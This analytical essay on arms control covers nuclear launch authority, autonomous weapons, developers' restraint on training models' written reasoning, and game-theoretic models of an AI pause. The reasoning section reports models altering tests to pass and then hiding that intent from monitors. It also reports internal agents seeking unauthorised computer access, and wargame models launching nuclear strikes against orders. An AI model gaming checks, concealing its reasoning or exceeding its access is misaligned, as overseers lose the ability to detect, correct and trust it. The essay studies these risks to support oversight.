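The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently is one of the clearest successes. Governments agreed to it although a Chinese company was already advertising such a laser, and it has held so far without inspectors. Armies lost little by accepting it, because they may still use weaker lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. The ban also depends on what a laser is designed to do, not on its power, so a new kind of laser cannot make it obsolete.

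The rules for submarine warfare failed because obeying them put submarines in too much danger. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and bring its crew to safety before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at first, but a submarine on the surface gives up the concealment that protects it, and even a lightly armed merchant ship could then destroy it. Governments restated the rule in the 1930s, yet within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor the United States ordered its navy to sink Japanese ships without warning. The rule failed even though breaches were easy to detect, since a torpedoed ship is hard to hide.

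In their 2023 article *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre add that complete bans have generally survived wars better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. This may be partly because governments accept complete bans mainly for weapons they don't need. Lamberth and Scharre also stress the fear of retaliation, citing political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

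The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof lists eight factors that affect a ban's chances. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering, strikes soldiers and civilians alike, has proved to have little military value, and does nothing that other weapons cannot do. Its chances also improve if it is narrow and clear, follows an earlier rule, has public support, and attracts enough countries, including those that make or use the weapon. Crootof and another scholar, Sean Watts, both consider a weapon's effectiveness arguably the most important factor.

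By these standards, a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches resembles the laser ban. It covers a single decision, and many nuclear powers have other ways to ensure they can retaliate. A rule that a human must approve every drone strike is closer to the submarine rule, because it would make the drones less useful.

### Why leaders want to keep the launch decision

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. Russia was not part of the Lima agreement. The agreement did not define its terms and included no way to check compliance.

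A computer's main advantage in nuclear launch decisions is speed, and a country that can retaliate later has little need for it. The United States keeps submarines at sea with enough warheads to devastate any attacker, so a president can wait to be certain that an attack has happened. A mistaken launch would probably lead to the destruction of the country that made it.

A warning of nuclear attack is likely to be false because real attacks are so rare. A warning system that assesses the evidence once an hour and wrongly reports an attack once in a million assessments would raise a false alarm about once every 114 years. If real attacks came once in a thousand years, about nine alarms in ten would be false. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected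 a real attack to involve many more missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for rocket flames.

Tests of language models have given leaders little reason to let AI make nuclear launch decisions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2024 experiment in which five models made decisions for imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. These models are now well out of date, and a game with nothing at stake cannot show how a purpose-built military system would behave.

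### The case for a faster answer

Some strategists see a larger gain from automation. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive in less than 15 minutes. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to recognise an attack, choose a response and send the orders. They proposed an automated system that would carry out responses the president had chosen beforehand.

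David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* describes Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system for nuclear retaliation that became operational in 1985. Leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it had lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but rejected it. Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was real.

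The gain from automation therefore depends on how well a country's weapons and commanders could survive an attack. A country with well-hidden submarines gains least, and one that fears losing its missiles in their silos gains more. China has built hundreds of new silos, and the US Defense Department says China is working towards being able to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land. Launching on warning would put more pressure on China's leaders to decide quickly.

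The Lima agreement also covers only the final decision. Governments may still use AI to interpret radar data, identify targets and recommend a response. Fujimoto and Benz point out that an American plan to connect the armed forces through AI-supported command systems includes the network that controls nuclear weapons. A president with ten minutes to act on a computer's assessment would still make the decision, but might have little basis for questioning the assessment.

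Lamberth and Scharre note that an adversary would probably be unable to observe whether a government was keeping its promise to limit AI in nuclear command. Inspectors would need access to the systems that carry launch orders, and an enemy who understood those systems might be able to disable them. No nuclear power seems likely to accept such an inspection, which makes this an extreme case of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

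### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

President Donald Trump and Xi discussed a broader promise when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI. His wording varies in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

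A rule for any military decision would cover every drone strike and even the guns that warships use against incoming missiles, while a rule for major operations might affect hardly anything that either army wants to do.

According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The agreement that Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The 2024 promise was narrower, but both governments had put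 it in writing.

Human involvement may also achieve little. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed 168 people by the Iranian authorities' count, more than 110 of them children. Citing a Military Times investigation, Wan, Tefera and colleagues write in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that the likely cause was old data that still marked the school as a military compound, which had been processed by Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the paper's account is right, the people who approved the strike did not catch the mistake.

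### Why armies want autonomous weapons

The war in Ukraine has shown how much an army can gain from autonomy. Both sides rely heavily on small drones that pilots steer by radio, and both jam the radio signals. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army uses about 1.3 drones for each hit instead of 6.7.

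A person usually still chooses the target in these attacks, and software steers the drone through the last part of the flight. But a drone that can follow a tank without a radio link may need only a software update to search for tanks on its own.

Autonomy also reduces the number of people needed to operate weapons. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from a company called Swarmer in more than 100 missions, typically with three drones that set the timing of their strikes themselves. Three people could do a job that would otherwise have taken nine. When both sides' weapons react within seconds, an army that waits for a human to approve each shot may also fire too late.

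Even so, full autonomy is not yet common. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish that any had done so. In November 2026, activists said that armies had used drones that can strike independently, but only in a few places and not on a large scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Armies can also avoid jamming without making drones autonomous. In Ukraine, both sides fly drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable instead of by radio, although the cable limits their range and can snag.

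These alternatives reduce the gain from cheating on a ban but do not remove it. An army that complied would also be highly exposed if its enemy cheated. If it kept its radio links while the enemy secretly did without them, it could lose most of its drones to jamming while the enemy's got through. A ban on autonomous weapons therefore looks like a real prisoner's dilemma, unlike human control of nuclear launches.

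### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166–3 for a resolution calling for further consultations on these weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

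The CCW's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to turn this support into negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed talks on a set of rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the week. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text changed.

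| Time | What the text would have had governments do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or one or more "instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an "instrument" that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
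| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an "instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until the end. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, also blames the United States. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the weak text to opposition from large arms producers such as Russia and the United States. The members now have until 2028 to work on something that may or may not be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could take a more negative view.

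Wan and colleagues recommend that willing countries negotiate elsewhere, as they did for cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs. Those talks began in 2007 with a shared goal, a two-year deadline and decisions by vote, so no country had a veto. They produced a treaty with 111 signatories. The United States, Russia and China did not join, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty still damages the reputation of countries that use them.

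A treaty of this kind leaves its members vulnerable to countries that don't join. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025 because it feared Russia, which had never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the ban on anti-personnel mines for the same reason. Countries far from any likely enemy could give up autonomous weapons much more easily, but they are also the least likely to use them.

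### What inspectors could check

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a treaty on medium-range missiles, under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No such measurement reveals what an AI system will do. Researchers are trying to predict this from the inner workings of neural networks, but their methods do not yet give answers that all experts would accept.

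CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a narrower task for inspectors in its report *AI Verification*. They would examine only the parts of a drone that AI must not control, such as the system that releases a weapon, instead of trying to understand all of the drone's software. They could also look for AI chips and trace what they connect to. This would protect secrets in the rest of the drone, and it could show that, on the day of the inspection, AI was unable to fire the weapon.

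The country could install different software the next day. To detect this, CSET suggests recording a hash of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. A device could also monitor the faint radiation that electronics give off, which changes when they run different code. CSET says both ideas need more research. Lamberth and Scharre add that an alarm could itself be dangerous, because a harmless update just before a war could look like a breach. None of these methods would reveal drones that a country had never shown to inspectors.

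Limits on visible features would avoid the need to inspect software. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of banning all small armed drones, whether or not they have AI. This would be easier to check, because an observer could recognise a banned drone in a photograph or from its wreckage. The superpowers did something similar when they limited whole classes of missiles instead of trying to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. But a drone ban would be far more tempting to break, because armies would also have to give up drones flown by humans. Few armies would accept that after seeing how drones have been used in the war in Ukraine.

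Lamberth and Scharre suggest a more modest step, an agreement on how uncrewed ships should act near other vessels, based on the 1972 American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Other crews could see whether a ship kept its distance but not whether a human was steering it, and new software could change its behaviour overnight. Such an agreement might prevent accidental clashes, but it wouldn't keep humans in control of weapons.

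Records of attacks would allow a more direct check on human control. In a 2013 working paper, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that countries keep evidence of human control over each attack, such as what the operator saw and ordered. Countries could keep these records private and give an international body only a hash of each one. If someone questioned an attack, the country could open the record, and inspectors could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. Inspectors could also check a random sample, as in Wiesner's search for hidden missiles. If the records were honest, this would probably catch a country that often attacked without human approval.

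But a hash cannot prove that a record was true when it was made. A computer could generate the operator's approval, or a real operator could approve hundreds of targets without looking at them. A country at war might also refuse to open its records, or claim that the drone had destroyed them. The method would work best for a government that wanted to prove its innocence, because it would let other countries check its claim without learning much else.

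### Is a promise without checks worth making?

Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. This shows that governments accept such agreements, but it doesn't show whether they keep them. Scharre and Lamberth think formal inspection is unnecessary if countries can see for themselves whether others comply. That may explain the success of the laser ban, since soldiers and doctors would soon notice if many people were being blinded. Such observation would not help with nuclear launch systems, whose behaviour might become visible only in a war.

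The argument for promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is that the promise requires very little trust. If Russia secretly let a computer control its missiles, everyone would face a greater risk of accidental war, but the United States would not become safer by doing the same. A country therefore gains almost nothing by cheating and loses almost nothing by keeping the promise when a rival cheats, at least if its submarines can survive an attack. A public promise can also help officials who oppose automation resist commanders or contractors who want it, and make it harder for a later government to abandon the policy quietly. As with Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons, the promise may influence what other countries think is worth building.

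Critics can reply that governments would keep humans in charge anyway if automating launches gains them so little, and that the promise may fail just when it matters if the gain is larger than they admit. The Americans saw little use for germ weapons, but Soviet leaders disagreed and secretly ran a huge programme while party to a treaty that had no inspectors. A country that came to fear a sudden strike on its leaders could also automate its retaliation in secret. A reassuring promise could also distract governments from giving leaders more time to decide, for example by making missiles and communications harder to destroy.

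The danger of trusting a promise depends on what a country gives up because of it. The United States and China did not have to retire any weapons or relax their defences after the Lima meeting, so neither would lose much if the other broke the promise. On that basis the promise was worth making, even if its effect was small. An army that gave up autonomous drones because it trusted a similar promise could lose a war if the other side cheated.

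The two governments could make even an unverifiable promise more useful by agreeing on what it covers and asking each other about suspicious activity. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel could not reveal a secret launch program, but it might stop one side from mistaking the other's software failure for an attack.

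## AI developers and the training of written reasoning

Nobody can yet measure what an AI system will do, but many language models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act. Their developers read this reasoning, usually with the help of a second model, to catch mistakes and misconduct. Some developers have decided not to reward or penalise the reasoning, because they fear the model would learn to write whatever scores well.

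A company that breaks this restraint seems to gain little, and it damages a safeguard it uses itself. But outsiders can hardly check whether a company complies. The restraint also doesn't cover new designs that let models reason without writing anything down, which could benefit a company much more.

### Why developers leave the reasoning alone

Developers train these models partly by trial and error. A model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose the task is to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. A model may find that it can alter the tests instead, and its written reasoning (its chain of thought) will often mention the plan. If the grader takes off points for mentioning it, the model can avoid the penalty either by repairing the program honestly or by altering the tests without mentioning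 the plan.

A teacher who deducted marks for bad ideas in pupils' rough notes would have the same problem. The notes would get tidier, but the teacher could no longer use them to find out what the pupils had misunderstood.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, an OpenAI paper of March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch far more cheating on programming tasks than one that sees only its actions and outputs. The monitor could be a weaker model than the one it checked. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training score. A little of this pressure produced more capable and better-behaved models, but under too much of it the models kept cheating and stopped revealing their intent in their reasoning. They concluded that developers might have to give up the early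 improvement to keep the reasoning informative, which they called a "monitorability tax".

### Google's accidental penalty

Google later made the same mistake by accident. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. Yet signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

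If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by the words it used would have thought it had improved greatly, even though it was behaving worse.

Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, so the penalty probably caused the change. Still, the evidence comes from one small run of a model that Google did not release. Google's public account, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), presents the accident as an example of why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

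### Is there an agreement?

The best-known call for restraint is the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025). Its 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, as well as people from independent research groups and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They wrote that reading a model's reasoning is an imperfect but promising safeguard that developers could easily lose.

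Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers "consider the impact of development decisions" on whether people can still monitor a model's written reasoning. They did not ask companies to promise anything, and a researcher's name on a paper does not bind the researcher's employer.

Some companies had already made similar choices for their own reasons. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it wrote in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that it could not train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users if it wanted to use the text for monitoring. In February 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *Claude's extended thinking* that it had not applied its usual character training to the model's thoughts because it wanted the model to be free to think its way to an answer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has a section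 on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they do.

The companies made these similar choices separately, supported by a norm among researchers that spreads partly through people who work on the same problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote both the report on OpenAI's 2025 experiment and the position paper, and Anca Dragan of Google co-wrote the position paper and Google's account of the accident. But the companies have signed no common text, named no parties and set no penalty, so each can change its policy without breaking a promise to the others.

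AI developers have not agreed on what would count as a breach of restraint in training written reasoning. A company might penalise long reasoning to save money, which changes the text without judging its content. Training on the answer can also affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both and habits it learns for one may carry over to the other.

The wording of a norm against rewarding what a model writes in its reasoning can conflict with the norm's aim. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training can make reasoning more informative, including in models whose reasoning has become less informative. A company that did this would break the norm while serving its purpose. The paper adds that further work must establish whether the improvement survives later training and attempts to evade monitoring. If it does, developers would do better with a norm about results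 than with one against training the reasoning.

### What a company would gain

A company might break the norm to get tidier output. Raw reasoning can be rambling, rude or embarrassing, and a customer who sees a model consider something improper may not care that the model rejected the idea. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by showing users a summary of the reasoning. A company might also want the early improvement that Baker and colleagues found, especially if it is rushing to fix a model that cheats.

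But the company would also lose information about its own product. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's internal agents worked for several days to gain unauthorised access to the computers of OpenAI itself and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer whose own systems are at risk has a selfish reason to want readable reasoning. For such a company, T is probably no higher than R, which makes the restraint another case of Oye's Harmony.

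A company that does not train its models to write cleaner reasoning also seems to risk little if a rival does. It loses few customers and can still monitor its own models as well as before. It may suffer if the rival's model causes an accident, but copying the rival would not prevent that.

The company could still be tempted to breach the agreement because it bears only part of the harm that an unmonitored model might do. Hugging Face and the public bear some of it. A team inside the company may also gain from a breach when the company as a whole does not, as Soviet institutes did from germ weapons. For example, engineers who must fix a fault before a release date could find it convenient to let the grader read the reasoning, but the colleagues who monitor the model later would bear the loss.

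### Reasoning without text

The norm depends on a model having to write its reasoning down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work which found that on sufficiently difficult tasks, the written steps are a necessary part of the computation. If a model needs the text to solve the problem, it cannot easily leave out the important parts. But fewer and fewer tasks are difficult enough for this to apply.

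AISI tested this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any steps. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model tested earlier.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Recent models are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked, though this does not establish how often they would do so unasked. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found little such control across the leading models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in AISI's technical report, *Evidence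 & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the changes came faster than they had expected. AISI does not think other methods can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes models easier or harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Models reason better without text when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and some design changes have the same effect. Later training by trial and error, and training on text that other models wrote, can give a model more control over its written reasoning. The study measures these two abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. A company could therefore follow the norm perfectly and still lose much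 of the monitorability that the norm is meant to protect.

Better prediction is also central to making a model more capable, so no developer will give it up easily. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that all leading developers should follow OpenAI in publishing how their models' ability to reason without text changes as prediction improves. That would at least let others see how fast written reasoning is weakening as a safeguard.

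The choice of design is easier to control. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped model, which passes information through some of its layers several times and so can do more work before it writes the next word. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was using a technique that would reveal less of a model's thinking. Responding in *Red Alert* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this a safety red line and warned that it could make monitoring difficult or impossible.

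Such designs could be worth a lot of money. If 80 per cent of the computing a model uses on a task goes into writing its reasoning, a new design that halves that part would let the company do the task for 60 per cent of the old cost. A rival that keeps to written reasoning would have to charge more or accept a lower profit, so both the gain from cheating and the exposure would be large. A promise to avoid these designs could therefore be a real prisoner's dilemma and raise many of the same problems as an agreement to slow AI development. So far, the companies have settled on restraint where it costs them least.

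### What outsiders can see

The breach happens during training, which customers do not see. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* offers an inexpensive test of the finished model, in which a second model judges whether the reasoning is understandable and contains the steps needed to reach the answer. But the test needs the raw reasoning. In 2024, OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding it, since rivals could use the text to train their own models. This is a commercial version of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

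Even with the raw text, an outsider would struggle to tell why a model's reasoning had changed. Suppose an assessor examined 100 shortcuts that a model took at the start of Google's run and 100 from the end. The written reasoning would fail to mention about 11 of the first group and 36 of the second, a difference far too large for chance. But an outsider who receives only the finished model has no earlier version to compare it with. The 36 omissions could come from a penalty on the reasoning, or from a model that no longer needs to write down a simple plan.

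To find a breach reliably, someone has to inspect the training itself to see which text each grader receives. Two developers have begun to let outsiders work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

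OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI; Transluce, a non-profit research group; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Apollo Research calls its part a pilot. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

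Both arrangements could reveal a breach of this norm, but neither company set them up for that purpose. An assessor would need permission to read the training code and the records of past runs, and a reason to look there. An assessor assigned to examine only the behaviour of finished models would be little better able to detect a breach than a customer who could see the raw reasoning. A delay in publication would also delay any response by other companies.

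Assessors would find a deliberate policy more easily than an accident, because a policy would affect more training runs. Suppose a company does 1,000 runs a year, and assessors check a random 200 of them. If five runs let the grader read the reasoning, the assessors have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. If 50 do, they are almost certain to. They could do better by automatically searching the code for every run, if the company allowed it. They also depend on the company for a complete list of runs.

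Developers would not have to publish any secrets. A statement that no grader had read the reasoning in any run behind a released model would give rivals the information they need while revealing almost nothing about how the company trains. Coe and Vaynman suggested using a third party in this role for arms control, and METR is well placed to fill it for AI because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Rivals would still have to trust METR, which depends on each company's consent for access.

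The other developers would also need a way to respond to a breach. They could not credibly threaten to penalise their own models' reasoning, because that would mostly harm themselves, and a joint boycott might break competition law. Publicity would probably be the main penalty. It might be enough for a company that had made an honest mistake, because the company could discard the affected version and resume training from an earlier one. A company that had found a cheaper design would have much more to lose by giving it up.

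## Limits on frontier AI development

AI companies lose little by leaving their models' written reasoning alone. They and their governments would lose far more under an agreement to pause or cap the most capable AI, because these systems earn large sums and may one day determine which country is strongest. The temptation to cheat would depend on what would happen to the winner of the AI race, and experts disagree about that.

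The race is towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. If the first country to build it gains lasting dominance, T is very large. If that country is likely to lose control of it, T may be lower than R, because the cheating country would suffer the resulting catastrophe along with everyone else.

### What would the winner get?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, illustrates the second possibility with a hypothetical example of two countries. If your country rushes to build superintelligence while the other holds back, there is an even chance of human extinction or a world that your country leads. If the other country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 per cent, and the balance of power falls somewhere in between.

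A country that expects its rival to rush should rush too, since developing advanced AI first lowers the risk of extinction and leads to a world it prefers if humanity survives. But if the rival waits, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk. Suppose a government gives extinction a value of 0, a world of shared power a value of 1, and a world it leads a value of V. The expected value is then 0.9 if both countries wait (R) and half of V if it rushes while its rival waits (T), so cheating is better only if V is above 1.8. The government is therefore in a stag hunt if V is 1.5 and a prisoner's dilemma if V is 2.

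Carlsmith argues only that nobody should assume governments face a prisoner's dilemma. If each government assumes the other will cheat, both will rush and the prediction will come true. He accepts that a government might not believe in the danger. Such a government would rush whatever others did, and might even prefer a race to an agreement.

Many sceptics expect China to behave like this, or to sign an agreement and cheat. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned in 2025 that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a good argument against a unilateral pause, but a mutual pause would fail for this reason only if China doubted the danger, valued dominance very highly or could cheat without being caught. Carlsmith shares some of the worry, because a pause could give an authoritarian government time to catch up. He thinks advocates of restraint have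 been too quick to dismiss the danger of permanent authoritarian rule.

The leading country may be harder to persuade than its rival. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would only warn each other of large training runs. A leader that expected its advantage to become permanent would have no reason to give such a warning, though a country that expected to lose the race might welcome one.

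*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the dispute with two states that each choose to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. The states end up in one of four "worlds", depending on how bad losing control would be, how far apart they are and how much the winner gains.

| World | Stable outcome | Typical conditions |
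|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both see loss of control as far worse than losing the race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Both prefer a mutual pause but fear pausing alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader is well ahead, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | The states are nearly level and fear each other more than a catastrophe |

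Their formulas give the thresholds between these worlds. In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, with little technological uncertainty, both race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in the Trust world, and above 8.9 each pauses even if the other races. If the loser of a safe race still got 30 per cent of the winner's benefit, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

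Roussel and colleagues think the world is moving towards the conditions for a pause, because researchers, voters and governments have become more worried about losing control. They cite opinion polls, safety summits and a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures. This shows concern, but not how much anyone would give up. No company paused after the letter, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

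### A pause with a clock

Even if two countries both want a pause, each has to believe it could catch the other cheating in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Either can secretly resume capability work, and if the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both are racing again.

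Gan, an economist, derives the payoffs from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control of the technology is worth another 4. If neither country advances, each has half the control and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The chance is 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing the technology reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both comply, each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5. The same method gives 3.2 for advancing alone (T), 1.0 if both advance (P) and 0.6 for pausing alone (S). This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating gains a country 0.7.

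A cheat gets P if the other country catches it within the response window, and T otherwise. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of being caught in that time is at least

(T − R)/(T − P) = 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent

A country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. Those odds are enough to deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but they would not reassure one that fears a reckless rival.

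Each country gains R − P, or 1.5, from the agreement, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. The cost of monitoring rises during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to catch up with the leader's frozen technology, and inspectors have less time to reach the same 32 per cent.

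| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 at month 18.9, and the countries would then rather race than pay it. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8 of a planned 36, when too little of the pause would remain for a cheater to catch up. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If restarting development after cheating was discovered took two months longer, the agreement could last only until month 10.9 instead of 18.9. If the follower committed to matching the leader's safety research, the agreement could last until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries.

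A follower can catch up sooner when the rivals are similar. At the start of the pause, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for at Gan's basic price.

A modest difference in the estimated danger of a lone advance can matter more than a large change in the cost of monitoring. Gan does not work this out, but it follows from his formulas. If the chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone were 32 per cent instead of the 20 he assumes, T would fall to 2.6 and the detection needed would fall to about 6 per cent. The agreement could then last until month 31.8 even if monitoring cost three times as much. At 34 per cent, T would equal R and no monitoring would be needed.

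Greater danger can also undermine cooperation by weakening the threat to retaliate. If a race would almost certainly end in disaster, a country that caught its rival cheating might prefer to stay paused. Gan tests this by taking the risks, like the rest of his model, from a scenario in which a full race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. For about the first six months, the threat to restart the race is not credible, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The agreement can work only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less deadly and before monitoring becomes too expensive.

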